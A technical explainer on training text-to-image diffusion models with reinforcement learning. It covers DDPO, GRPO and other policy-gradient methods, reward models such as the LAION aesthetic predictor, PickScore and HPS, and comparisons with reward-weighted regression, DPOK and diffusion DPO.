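ByteDance's newer *Source code for verl_omni.pipelines.schedulers.flow_match_sde* (2026), written for flow-matching models, also takes the mean. One of its three sampler options leaves out the division by 2σ² as well, so the same clip range lets the policy move by a different amount. Anyone copying a clip range between programs has to check how each computes the log-probability. Language models mostly avoid this problem by clipping each token separately. For example, the training documentation of Thinking Machines, an AI company, applies a range of 0.2 to each token.

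δ measures the shift in the mean relative to σ_t, so the same absolute shift changes the ratio more at steps with less noise. DDPO nevertheless uses one clip range for all steps. ByteDance's code supports GRPO-Guard, a later method that normalises the ratios to make clipping work better.

### Comparing images for the same prompt

Suppose the reward is the negative of the file size in kilobytes, and zebra pictures average 100 kilobytes while whale pictures average 50. A 90-kilobyte zebra picture is better than usual for its prompt and a 60-kilobyte whale picture is worse, although the whale picture has the higher reward. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt gives +10 for the zebra picture and −10 for the whale picture.

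Subtracting the average reward as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can greatly reduce the noise. In the previous section's two-step example, adding 10 to every reward would raise the standard deviation of a single-trajectory estimate from 2.29 to 28.4. Even with 256 trajectories, the standard error would be 1.8, larger than the true gradient of 1.5. Subtracting the average reward would bring the standard error back to 0.14.

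Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation puts all prompts on a similar scale. It also changes the objective by giving more influence to prompts whose images have nearly equal rewards, even if the small differences come only from errors in the reward model.

Black and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. One training configuration on Hugging Face stores the latest 32 rewards per prompt and requires at least 16 before using them. Until then, it normalises rewards across the whole batch. With 45 prompts and 256 images per iteration, each prompt gets about six images, so it reaches 16 rewards in three iterations. With the 398 animals in the file-size experiments, this would take about 25 iterations, and many of the stored rewards would then come from much earlier versions of the model. If training has raised the rewards since,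 the old average is too low, and ordinary images receive positive advantages. The same configuration limits every advantage to between −5 and 5 so that a single extreme reward can't dominate an update.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which became popular for training language models, needs no stored rewards. It generates a group of G samples for one prompt and compares them with each other:

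A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Normalizing rewards within a group of four images from the same prompt turns rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* generates 16 texts per prompt. With groups of that size, 256 images would cover only 16 prompts per iteration, but each image would be compared only with others from the current model. If all the images in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

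Subtracting the group's mean reward from each sample's reward multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, because the mean includes the sample's own reward. This shrinks the expected gradient by about 6% for a group of 16 but doesn't change its direction.

PPO usually trains a second network, called a value network, to predict the expected reward from each state. For a diffusion model, this network would have to predict the reward from noisy, half-finished images. DDPO and GRPO avoid the value network, but they give every step of a trajectory the same advantage.

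### Guidance during training

Classifier-free guidance raises the question of which prediction to train. At a guidance weight of w = 5, the sampler uses five times the prediction with the prompt minus four times the prediction without it. Ordinary diffusion training would improve the two separately. Black and colleagues thought it made no sense to train the prediction without a prompt on its own, since the reward may depend on the prompt. But when they trained only the prediction with the prompt, performance fell quickly after the first round.

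They suspect that each update upsets the balance between the predictions with and without the prompt. If training changes only the prediction with the prompt, the guided prediction changes by five times as much. The next images are then worse, and the model trains on those. To prevent this, they fix w and use the guided prediction in both the training loss and the sampler.

An experiment in the appendix compares training with and without guidance. It uses RWR rather than DDPO, in a form that trains only on images that meet a reward threshold. Guidance during training made no difference after one round of generating and training, but became essential in later rounds.

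DDPO has a more direct reason to include guidance in the loss: the policy gradient needs the log-probability of the step the sampler took, and the sampler drew that step from a Gaussian centered on the guided mean. A loss that uses only the prompt-conditioned prediction computes the probability under a different policy, so the ratios differ from 1 before any weights are updated.

Hugging Face's program makes guidance optional in the loss, but clipping would make leaving it out more harmful. If the guided and unguided means differ by more than about 0.014σ per number, the averaged ratio typically falls below the clipping limit of 0.9999. The program then ignores nearly all steps with negative advantages and learns almost entirely from images that scored above average. Including guidance avoids this but requires two network predictions per step during training, as in sampling.

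### Hardware, time and low-rank adaptation

Black and colleagues trained DDPO on a cluster of Google TPUs (a v4-64 pod), where generating and training on 50,000 images took about four hours. The run involved about 195 iterations, 780 updates and 2.5 million denoising steps. The program computes each denoising step twice, once to generate the image and once to train on it. Computing rewards can also require separate hardware. For prompt alignment, LLaVA, the vision-language model that described the images, ran on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

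Black later rewrote the method in PyTorch, a common machine learning library, for ordinary GPUs. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *ddpo-pytorch*, 100 iterations take about four hours on eight A100s, and fine-tuning Stable Diffusion with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less than 10 gigabytes of GPU memory.

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, B and A, so that the network uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the addition has rank 4, then B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, which leaves 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million. This saves memory because the program needs gradients, and AdamW's running averages of them, only for the numbers being trained. Hugging Face uses rank 4 and adds the small matrices only to the network's attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other and to the prompt.

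Black and colleagues trained all the weights of the denoising network in their main experiments. To compare their method with that of Fan and colleagues, they switched to LoRA and had to raise the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 to get comparable performance.

A single small GPU can run the same experiments by generating one image at a time and adding up gradients over many images before each update. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code's default settings are meant only to get the program running quickly, and good results require many more images per iteration.

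## What happens when image models are trained on file size, aesthetics and prompt alignment?

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 separately on four rewards. Two depend on file size, one on predicted beauty, and one on how well the image fits its prompt. Few people need pictures with unusually small or large files, but file size can be measured exactly, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain any strange changes in the pictures.

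### Small files and large files

Black and colleagues compute the file-size rewards by saving each finished image as a JPEG. The reward is the negative of the file size in kilobytes for the compressibility task, and the file size itself for the incompressibility task. All the images are 512 by 512 pixels, so differences in file size come only from what the images show. Each prompt names one of 398 animals and nothing else.

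Because DDPO normalises the rewards for each prompt, measuring file size in bytes instead of kilobytes wouldn't change the training. The task that rewards smaller files and the one that rewards larger files differ only in the sign of the advantages, so if both runs generated the same picture, one would make it more probable and the other would make it less probable.

How JPEG works helps explain what the models learned. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. It rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns, and stores the result in a code that takes little space for zeros, so a uniform block needs only a few bits. With JPEG's standard code tables and colour stored at half resolution, a blank image of this size takes about 5 kilobytes, which is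 close to the smallest file the model could produce.

The model trained on compressibility removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals' surfaces, which made more of the blocks nearly uniform. The model trained on incompressibility added noise and sharp edges, which require many fine patterns in every block. Black and colleagues plotted average reward against the number of reward queries, and file size moved in the rewarded direction in both tasks. The only feedback for either model was one number per image, with no instructions about backgrounds or edges.

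With longer training, the animals disappear because the reward doesn't depend on them. The file-size tasks are still used as tests, though. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the rewards it uses to compare newer methods with DDPO.

### A score for beauty

The third reward is the output of the LAION aesthetic predictor. LAION, an organisation that publishes large image datasets, built the predictor to find attractive pictures among billions of web images. Its task is to predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

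The predictor works in two stages. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, first converts the picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. A linear model then computes

score = w · e + b,

where e is the embedding, and w and b are fixed numbers fitted to the ratings. The prompt doesn't appear in the formula. A beautiful picture of the wrong animal therefore scores just as well as a beautiful picture of the right one.

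LAION also tried larger networks in place of the linear model. Some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but Schuhmann and his collaborators preferred the linear model because they liked the pictures it ranked highest. The predictor therefore reflects their taste as well as the raters'.

Black and colleagues report 176,000 ratings for the aesthetic predictor. This number matches one of the predictor's sources, which Biderman describes in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* as a collection of AI-generated images rated by users. Schuhmann lists two more sources for the second version of the predictor: 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography competition website. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a total of over 400,000 ratings and states that Black and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

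The people who gave these ratings may not represent everyone who looks at pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026) audits the predictor on three datasets and raises the question of whose taste it represents, since developers use it to select training images and to evaluate generated ones.

According to Schuhmann, Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on web images that this predictor had scored 5 or higher. DDPO then used reinforcement learning to train the model to raise the same kind of score directly, using prompts that each named one of 45 common animals.

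The model trained on aesthetic scores shifted from photographs to artwork. Black and colleagues say its pictures tended towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings, which they took as a sign of what the LAION predictor rates highly. But their scoring program contained an error. In a footnote to the same article, Black admits that the aesthetic score model was "not exactly… correct" and mentions Google's TPUs, number formats and the CLIP image encoder. The line drawings may therefore reflect what the faulty program scored highly rather than what the LAION predictor would.

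Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, obtained replacement results from Black and colleagues. In these, DDPO reached an average score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Other groups report similar values for other versions of Stable Diffusion:

- *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) reports that DDPO raised the average for Stable Diffusion v2.1 from 5.95 to 7.06, measured on the animal prompts used for training.
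- Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on eight H20 GPUs, and DDPO needed 12.3 hours to reach a score of 7. At 4.55 minutes per batch, this comes to about 160 batches.

The average score rose from about 6 to 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and very few real pictures score this high. Of the 2.37 billion web images with English captions that LAION scored, about 12 million reached 6 or more, and only 625,000, or roughly one in 3,800, reached 6.5. The trained model's average picture therefore scores higher than almost everything in the collection from which Stable Diffusion's developers drew its training data. Such scores could mean that the pictures are exceptionally attractive, but the predictor had few real images in this range to learn from.

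### Describing the picture and checking the description

For the fourth reward, the vision-language model LLaVA describes the image, and BERTScore measures how similar that description is in meaning to the prompt, so nobody has to rate the images.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding that depends on the surrounding text. For every token in the prompt, it finds the most similar token in the description. The version Black and colleagues used, called recall, averages these similarities:

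R = (1/n) · Σ_i max_j cos(u_i, v_j).

Here u_i is the embedding of the i-th of n prompt tokens, v_j is the embedding of the j-th description token, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

Suppose the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA's description is "a dolphin is riding a bicycle on a beach". "Bike" matches "bicycle" closely, and nothing in the prompt needs to match "beach", so the additional detail costs little or nothing. If the five similarities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the reward is 0.93. For a description of a dolphin jumping out of the water, they might be 0.9, 0.95, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.73. (These similarities are invented for illustration.)

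The second picture fails the task completely and still gets most of the reward, because three of the five words match well. This is why a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in how well the picture fits the prompt, as Black and colleagues caution. The average score rose for all three activities in their experiment, but the improvement is easier to see in the pictures than in the scores.

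The prompts combined the same 45 animals with the activities "riding a bike", "playing chess" and "washing dishes", for 135 combinations. Black and colleagues chose these scenes because Stable Diffusion often failed to draw them. During training, images from the same random seed came to show the requested scene, such as a hedgehog on a bike, a shark washing dishes or an ant playing chess.

The original model never produced a successful picture for the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike." A policy gradient can only reinforce what the model happens to generate, so Black and colleagues argue that this prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone.

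BERTScore weakens the argument slightly because it gives partial credit. A picture of a dolphin next to a bike would probably earn more than one with only a dolphin, so training on this prompt could teach the model to include both. But rewarding the two objects separately doesn't teach the model how to put the dolphin on the bike.

The model can learn to draw a dolphin riding a bike from images generated for other prompts. With 256 images per iteration and 135 prompts, each prompt gets about two images, but about 85 images come from prompts that end in "riding a bike". Some of these show a dog or a bear on a bike and earn a high reward. The same network parameters generate all the animals, and the frozen text encoder represents the words "riding a bike" in a similar way each time. An update that makes a dog on a bike more probable can therefore also change the pictures of dolphins. Once a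 dolphin on a bike appears by chance, the model can learn from that prompt directly.

The pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward contained no term for style. Black and colleagues suspect this happened because animals doing human things are more likely to appear in cartoons than in photographs in the original training data. If so, making the pictures more cartoonish would be the easiest way to get the content right, since the model had already learned to draw such scenes in that style.

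The reward could also have contributed. LLaVA may describe a simple drawing with clear outlines more accurately than a cluttered photograph, in which case cartoons would score higher even when both pictures show the correct scene. One could test this by having LLaVA describe photographs and drawings of the same scenes and comparing the scores.

### From 45 animals to other subjects

Black and colleagues checked whether the effects of training extended beyond the training prompts. They tested the aesthetic model on 38 animals and 50 everyday objects that were not in the training list. The improvement carried over to the new animals and, slightly less strongly, to the objects.

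"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" compares this generalization to language models that learn to follow instructions in English and also improve at following them in other languages. A simpler explanation may be enough for the aesthetic model. The aesthetic predictor applies the same formula to every picture, so a change of style that raises the score for cats will probably raise it for teapots too. Nothing in training encouraged the model to limit the new style to animals. Someone who asks this model for an ordinary photograph of a teapot may therefore get a drawing.

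The generalisation of prompt alignment is harder to explain as a change of style. According to Black and colleagues, the model improved on new animals, such as a capybara washing dishes, on new activities, such as a dog doing laundry or a parrot driving a car, and on prompts where both were new. It improved much less when an inanimate object replaced the animal, as in "a tree riding a bike" or "an apple playing soccer".

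The evidence is a set of selected examples, each with three images from one random seed, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Still, it suggests that training affected something more general than the 135 combinations, perhaps how the model places any animal in a human role. The weaker results for trees and apples fit this explanation.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Since 2023, researchers have mostly replaced the aesthetic predictor with models that take both the image and the prompt into account. People find it easier to choose between two pictures than to give each a number, so these reward models learn from comparisons. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one image to another depends on the difference between their scores:

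P(image 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_1 − s_2))).

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any of these probabilities, so scores from different reward models aren't comparable.

Three such models appear again and again in the literature:

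- ImageReward learned from trained annotators who compared several images for the same prompt. They considered both fit to the prompt and visual quality.
- PickScore is a version of CLIP trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by people who used a web application to generate images from their own prompts.
- The Human Preference Score (HPS) is also a version of CLIP. Its first version learned from choices on a Discord server for image generation, and the second, HPSv2, from a larger set of comparisons by hired annotators.

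*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares these models on four datasets of human preferences. The numbers are the percentage of comparisons in which each model gives the higher score to the image that people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | ImageReward data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
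| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 61.6 |
| HPS | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 | 61.2 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3, 7 billion parameters | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 66.8 |
| DRM, about 2 billion parameters | 73.4 | 82.2 | 74.0 | 64.1 |

HPSv2 was trained on the HPDv2 dataset, and HPSv3 on HPDv3. Among the three older types of model, PickScore does best on Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 does best on HPDv2, so part of their accuracy comes from training on one kind of image and one group of judges. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt but still beats ImageReward on HPDv2, so people's choices in that dataset must depend a good deal on how the images look in general.

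Even the best model disagrees with people on about one in three pairs of images in the ImageReward data. No model could reach 100% agreement, because people also disagree with each other, but training on such a score will often reinforce the image that people like less.

The choice of reward model also affects the style of the images. When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the 45 animal prompts with each of three rewards, HPSv2 generally produced more colourful and less photorealistic images than the aesthetic predictor or PickScore. They differentiated the reward instead of using a policy gradient, but used the same kind of objective.

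Yan and colleagues measured how much two of the rewards overlap under DDPO. When training on PickScore brought that score to 22, the aesthetic score was 6.24. When training on the aesthetic predictor brought its score to 7, PickScore was 21.4. Neither run reached the other's target, so a high score on one reward doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

### Vision-language judges and automatic checks

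Newer reward models often start from a vision-language model instead of CLIP. HPSv3, for example, adds a scoring layer to one and trains it on human comparisons, so it outputs a number instead of text. Other judges answer questions in words, as LLaVA did for Black and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues cite VisionReward, which scores several aspects of an image separately, and another judge that generates its reasoning as text before its verdict.

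Zhang and colleagues argue that these models still share a weakness with CLIP because their image encoders learned to match pictures with text, which mostly describes what a picture contains rather than how well it is composed. DRM therefore builds its reward model from a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and trains it on 1.4 million comparisons. DRM beats the 2-billion-parameter version of HPSv3 on all four datasets, but the 7-billion-parameter version beats DRM on three of them.

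DRM can also score partly denoised images. Its accuracy on HPDv3 is 74.0% for clean images, 73.0% at noise level 500 of 1,000, and 65.1% at level 750. This makes it possible to reward individual denoising steps separately.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same image generator on three different rewards. Its HPSv3 score rose from 8.95 to 9.71 with HPSv3 as the reward, and to 10.07 with DRM. The two reward models learned from overlapping data, which may help explain why training on DRM raised the HPSv3 score more than training on HPSv3 itself. The overlap also means that a high HPSv3 score isn't independent evidence that DRM made the pictures better.

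Some requirements don't depend on taste, and a program can check them. GenEval, originally a benchmark, uses prompts that specify objects, numbers, colours and positions, such as "three red apples". An object detector, trained on photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the objects, finds the objects in the generated image, and the program checks their number and positions. A separate classifier checks the colours, but none of these tests measures whether the image looks good.

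When a prompt asks for written words, a text-recognition program reads the words in the image. A common reward divides the number of single-character corrections needed to match the requested text by that text's length, then subtracts the result from one. If the prompt asks for an "OPEN LATE" sign and the program reads "OPEN LATTE", one correction in nine characters gives a reward of 0.89. The program is trained on images of text and needs no human preference data, but it can misread unusual lettering that a person would understand.

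Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, report PickScore, HPS version 2.1 and GenEval results for several recent methods. Many projects combine rewards, for example one for appearance and one for fit to the prompt. If the scores are simply added, and one typically varies by 50 points between images while the other varies by half a point, the first decides nearly every comparison. Multi-GRPO, a method Liu and colleagues describe, instead computes a separate normalised advantage for each reward, then adds these with weights the designer chooses.

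## Do policy gradients beat reward-weighted likelihood training?

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is a simpler way than DDPO to train a diffusion model on a reward. The model generates images and is then trained on them with the ordinary denoising loss, with more weight on the better ones. RWR needs neither the log-probabilities of denoising steps nor importance ratios. Black and colleagues compared the two methods on three rewards, and DDPO did better on all of them. They attribute this to RWR's reliance on an approximate likelihood, but the methods also differed in how often the model generated new images and in what the model learned from bad ones.

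### Generate, weight, retrain, repeat

In each round of RWR, the current model generates a large set of images (10,000 in Black and colleagues' experiments). The program computes the reward once per image and converts the rewards into weights. Then it trains the model on these images with the denoising loss, multiplying each squared error by the image's weight. The updated model generates the images for the next round.

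The standard weights are exponential:

w = exp(β · r(x_0, c)) / Z,

where Z makes the weights for each prompt add up to one. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the weights favour high rewards. At β = 0 all images count equally, and at a very large β only the best image counts.

Black and colleagues list β = 0.2 for all their rewards. If their program applied it to the raw rewards, its effect differed greatly between tasks. On the compressibility task, images of 90, 100 and 110 kilobytes would receive weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Images with aesthetic scores of 6.5, 6 and 5.5 would receive weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so training would barely favor the higher-scoring images.

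The second version of RWR avoids this problem. It gives a weight of 1 to images whose reward reaches a threshold and 0 to the rest, which amounts to repeatedly filtering the model's output and training on what remains. The threshold is set separately for each prompt to discard the lowest-scoring 90% of images. With 45 animals, each prompt gets about 222 images per round, and the filter keeps 22 of them. With the 398 animals of the file-size tasks, it keeps only two or three per prompt.

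### The distribution RWR aims for

The exponential weights come from an optimisation problem with a known solution. Let p_old be the model that generated the images. The problem is to find the distribution p with the highest expected reward, minus a KL penalty for moving away from p_old:

maximise E_(x_0∼p) [ r(x_0, c) ] − λ · KL(p ‖ p_old).

The solution is the reward-tilted distribution,

p*(x_0 | c) = p_old(x_0 | c) · exp(r(x_0, c) / λ) / Z,

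where Z now makes the total probability equal to one. To see why, insert p* into the definition of the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ p*) = KL(p ‖ p_old) − E_(x_0∼p) [ r(x_0, c) ] / λ + log Z.

Multiplying by −λ and rearranging gives

E_(x_0∼p) [ r(x_0, c) ] − λ · KL(p ‖ p_old) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(p ‖ p*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, log Z doesn't depend on p, and the last divergence is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the best possible choice.

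The next step is to fit the model to p* by maximum likelihood, which means raising the average of log p_θ over images from p*. The program has only images from p_old, but importance sampling can correct for that:

E_(x_0∼p*) [ log p_θ(x_0 | c) ] = E_(x_0∼p_old) [ (exp(βr) / Z) · log p_θ(x_0 | c) ], with β = 1/λ.

The right side is likelihood training with RWR's weights.

Suppose a model produces photographs 70% of the time, with a reward of 5, and drawings 30% of the time, with a reward of 6. With β = 1, each perfect round of RWR multiplies the odds of a drawing by e, or about 2.7, so the share of drawings rises to 54% after one round, 76% after two and 90% after three. The KL penalty limits only how far the model moves from the previous round, so over k rounds the exponent grows to kβr, and the model drifts towards producing only the highest-scoring images.

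### Where the argument fails for diffusion models

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) requires log p_θ(x_0 | c), which is intractable for a diffusion model, so it substitutes the denoising loss, which comes from the evidence lower bound. Raising a lower bound on the likelihood doesn't guarantee that the likelihood rises, and the simplified loss also drops the bound's weights on the individual steps. Black and colleagues conclude that RWR has no theoretical justification for diffusion models.

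This objection seems somewhat too harsh, because an unlimited network with unlimited data would still learn the tilted distribution. For any noisy image, the prediction with the lowest weighted squared error is the weighted average of all the noises that could have produced it. A perfect diffusion model of the tilted distribution would make the same prediction, which is the best one at every noise level, however much each level counts in the loss. The objection does apply to real networks, which can't make every prediction perfectly and have to accept larger errors on some predictions to reduce errors on others.

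RWR's weights also can't be negative. A policy gradient with advantages moves the model away from images that score below average, whereas RWR only imitates them less. Fan and colleagues give a good example in the prompt "Four roses", for which Stable Diffusion tends to draw whiskey because a brand has that name. The model's images scored −0.52 on average with ImageReward. One form of their supervised method adds 2 to every reward to get the weight, so a typical whiskey picture would have a weight of 1.48, about half that of a picture of flowers with a reward of 1. Training would still teach the model to draw the whiskey. (Their policy gradient raised the average to 1.12, and the model drew flowers.)

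This would matter less than it appears if the likelihoods were exact. At the start of a round, the average gradient of log p_θ over the model's own images is zero, so subtracting a constant from all the weights doesn't change the expected gradient, and the unwanted pull towards bad images cancels on average. But a network trained on real photographs can usually still reduce its denoising error on generated images, so the average gradient of the denoising loss isn't zero. If every image earned the same reward, DDPO's advantages would all be zero and the model wouldn't change, while RWR would continue training it to imitate its own output, including the mistakes.

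Allowing negative weights creates two problems. Training would increase the squared error on samples with negative weights, and that error has no upper limit. This would also lower only a lower bound on the likelihood, which doesn't ensure that the likelihood itself falls. Fan and colleagues therefore set any negative weight to zero, and they report that supervised training could fail without this rule.

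### The comparison at equal reward queries

Black and colleagues compared both versions of RWR with two versions of DDPO, one making a single update per batch and the other making four. The rewards were compressibility, incompressibility and the aesthetic score. They plotted average reward against the number of reward queries, because evaluating the reward is often the bottleneck in practice. Both versions of DDPO outperformed both versions of RWR on all three tasks. The two versions of RWR did about equally well, so Black and colleagues recommend the threshold version, which is simpler and needs fewer resources. A badly chosen β probably can't explain why RWR did worse than DDPO, because the threshold version has no β and also did worse.

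The paper treats the result as evidence that the multi-step decision problem is the better formulation. But the training schedules were very different. The last two rows of this table follow from the others by arithmetic:

| | DDPO, four updates | DDPO, one update | RWR, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per round | 256 | 256 | 10,000 |
| Updates per round | 4 | 1 | 400 |
| Images per update | 64 | 256 | 128 |
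| Rounds in 50,000 queries | 195 | 195 | 5 |
| Updates in 50,000 queries | 780 | 195 | 2,000 |

RWR generated new images only five times in 50,000 queries. By the end of a round, it was training on images from a model 399 updates old, while DDPO never trained on images more than three updates old. Black and colleagues chose these schedules because policy gradients require on-policy data, whereas RWR was designed for data from other policies. Each method therefore ran under conditions that supposedly suit it, but the experiment changes both the data and the objective.

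The same number of queries also doesn't mean the same amount of training. DDPO trains on all fifty denoising steps of every image, about 2.5 million steps in total. If RWR drew one random noise level each time it used an image, as ordinary diffusion training does, its 2,000 updates covered 256,000 noisy images, about a tenth as many. RWR took about as long as DDPO to reach 50,000 images, although on different TPU hardware. Getting more training out of each query is an advantage when the reward is slow or expensive, but it makes the result weaker evidence about likelihoods.

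### More rounds with fewer images

To address the question about old data, Black and colleagues varied how often RWR collected new images. At one extreme, the pretrained model generated all N images at once, and RWR trained on them in a single round. In the other runs, RWR trained for k rounds, each with N/k images from the latest model. More rounds helped up to a point, after which performance got worse. RWR did not reach the reward that DDPO eventually reached at any setting.

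So outdated images explain part of the original gap, but apparently not all of it. But the experiment kept the number of updates per round fixed at 400. At 128 images per update, that uses 51,200 images, counting repeats. With 10,000 images per round, the model trains on each one about five times. With 1,000 per round, it would train on each one about 51 times, or 512 times in the threshold version, which keeps only 100 of them. A model that trains on the same few images hundreds of times may start to memorise them, which could be why frequent rounds eventually did harm. The experiment therefore didn't test how RWR performs with data as fresh as DDPO's and a correspondingly small number of updates.

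The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the loss's two weaknesses. DDPO uses exact step probabilities and learns from below-average images, while RWR does neither. One could test them separately by running DDPO with all negative advantages set to zero. If it then performed no better than RWR, the exact step probabilities would explain little of DDPO's improvement over RWR.

### Training once on a fixed set of images

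The single-round extreme predates DDPO. In February 2023, Lee, Liu and colleagues published *Aligning Text-to-Image Models Using Human Feedback*, in which they learned a reward function from people's judgements of generated images and then trained Stable Diffusion with a reward-weighted loss. According to Fan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that project, the method improved the colours, numbers and backgrounds of objects but often made images oversaturated or unrealistic. They suspected that the fixed dataset caused this, since every image in it came from the original model.

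*DPOK* compares the two methods using Stable Diffusion v1.5, LoRA and ImageReward. The researchers trained separate models for four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. For each prompt, the supervised method used 20,000 images from the original model, while the policy gradient used 20,000 images generated during training. The supervised runs made 8,000 updates with a batch size of 128, and the policy gradient runs made 10,000 with a batch size of 32, so the supervised models weren't short of training.

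Both methods included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. For the policy gradient, it was an upper bound on the KL divergence between the final image distributions. For supervised training, Fan and colleagues tried two penalties. One adds a constant γ to every reward, which makes the weights more equal. The other penalises the squared distance between the new network's prediction and the original network's. They used the second, with γ = 2, because it improved image quality more.

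Both methods raised ImageReward above the original model's level, and the policy gradient raised it further on all four prompts. The supervised models scored lower on the LAION aesthetic predictor than the policy gradient models, and in some cases lower than the original. Eight people then compared pairs of anonymous image sets. Each set had four images, drawn from 160 per model, and both sets in a pair used the same random seeds. On average, people preferred the policy gradient models' images for both fit to the prompt and image quality. Fan and colleagues show these results in bar charts without printed values.

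On the green rabbit prompt, the policy gradient with the penalty achieved both a high ImageReward and a high aesthetic score. In supervised training, the penalty reduced the oversaturation but also lowered ImageReward, and larger values of γ made this trade-off worse. Fan and colleagues explain that supervised training applies the penalty only to the fixed images, while the policy gradient evaluates both the reward and the distance from the original model on images the current model generates.

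There is a more basic reason to expect the supervised method to lose. Its weights are the shifted rewards themselves, not their exponentials, which limits what even perfect training could achieve. If the original images have an average reward of m and a variance of s², then fitting the weighted images exactly gives a new average of

m + s² / (m + γ).

With m = 0, s = 1 and γ = 2, the gain is half a point, and no further rounds add to it. (This gain is for the first penalty, but the second has the same optimum if the original network denoises its own images perfectly.) The policy gradient keeps sampling from the improved model, so only the KL penalty limits its gain. *DPOK* therefore gives good evidence that repeated generation beats a single round. It doesn't test a supervised method that also generates new images, so it can't show whether the policy gradient itself made the difference.

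Implementation details can matter just as much. For "A dog on the moon", adding a value network to the policy gradient raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51. Black and colleagues trained a single DDPO model on all four prompts without a KL penalty, and at 20,000 queries it scored higher than the published *DPOK* results on every prompt.

Fan and colleagues also trained on larger sets of prompts, using a value network and 50,000 images:

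| Training prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 captions from MS-COCO | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 prompts from DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

Alignment improved in both cases, and predicted beauty barely changed. Without a supervised run on the same prompts, however, these results show only that the policy gradient can handle more than one prompt at a time.

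### Learning from pairs of images

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the denoising loss but also learns from bad images. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023, and Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. It uses pairs of images for the same prompt, a preferred one x⁺ and a rejected one x⁻. Solving the formula for the reward-tilted distribution for the reward gives r = λ · log(p* / p_pretrained) + λ · log Z. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so log Z cancels, and the program can train the image model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The log-likelihoods are still intractable, so the diffusion version replaces them with denoising errors. Let d(x) be the current network's squared error on a noisy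 version of x minus the pretrained network's error on the same noisy image. The loss is then

L = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp( k · (d(x⁺) − d(x⁻)) )) ],

where k is proportional to λ. Minimising it makes the network better than the pretrained one at denoising the preferred image and worse at denoising the rejected one. Once the difference is large the loss becomes nearly flat, which keeps the error on the rejected image from growing without restraint.

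Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, compared a policy gradient with DPO, RWR and plain supervised fine-tuning. Their model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, which learns the velocity that carries noise to data. Every method generated groups of 24 images per prompt but used them differently:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained on the best image in each group.
- RWR trained on the whole group with exponential weights.
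- DPO took the best image as preferred and the worst as rejected.
- Flow-GRPO, their policy gradient method, computed an advantage for every image.

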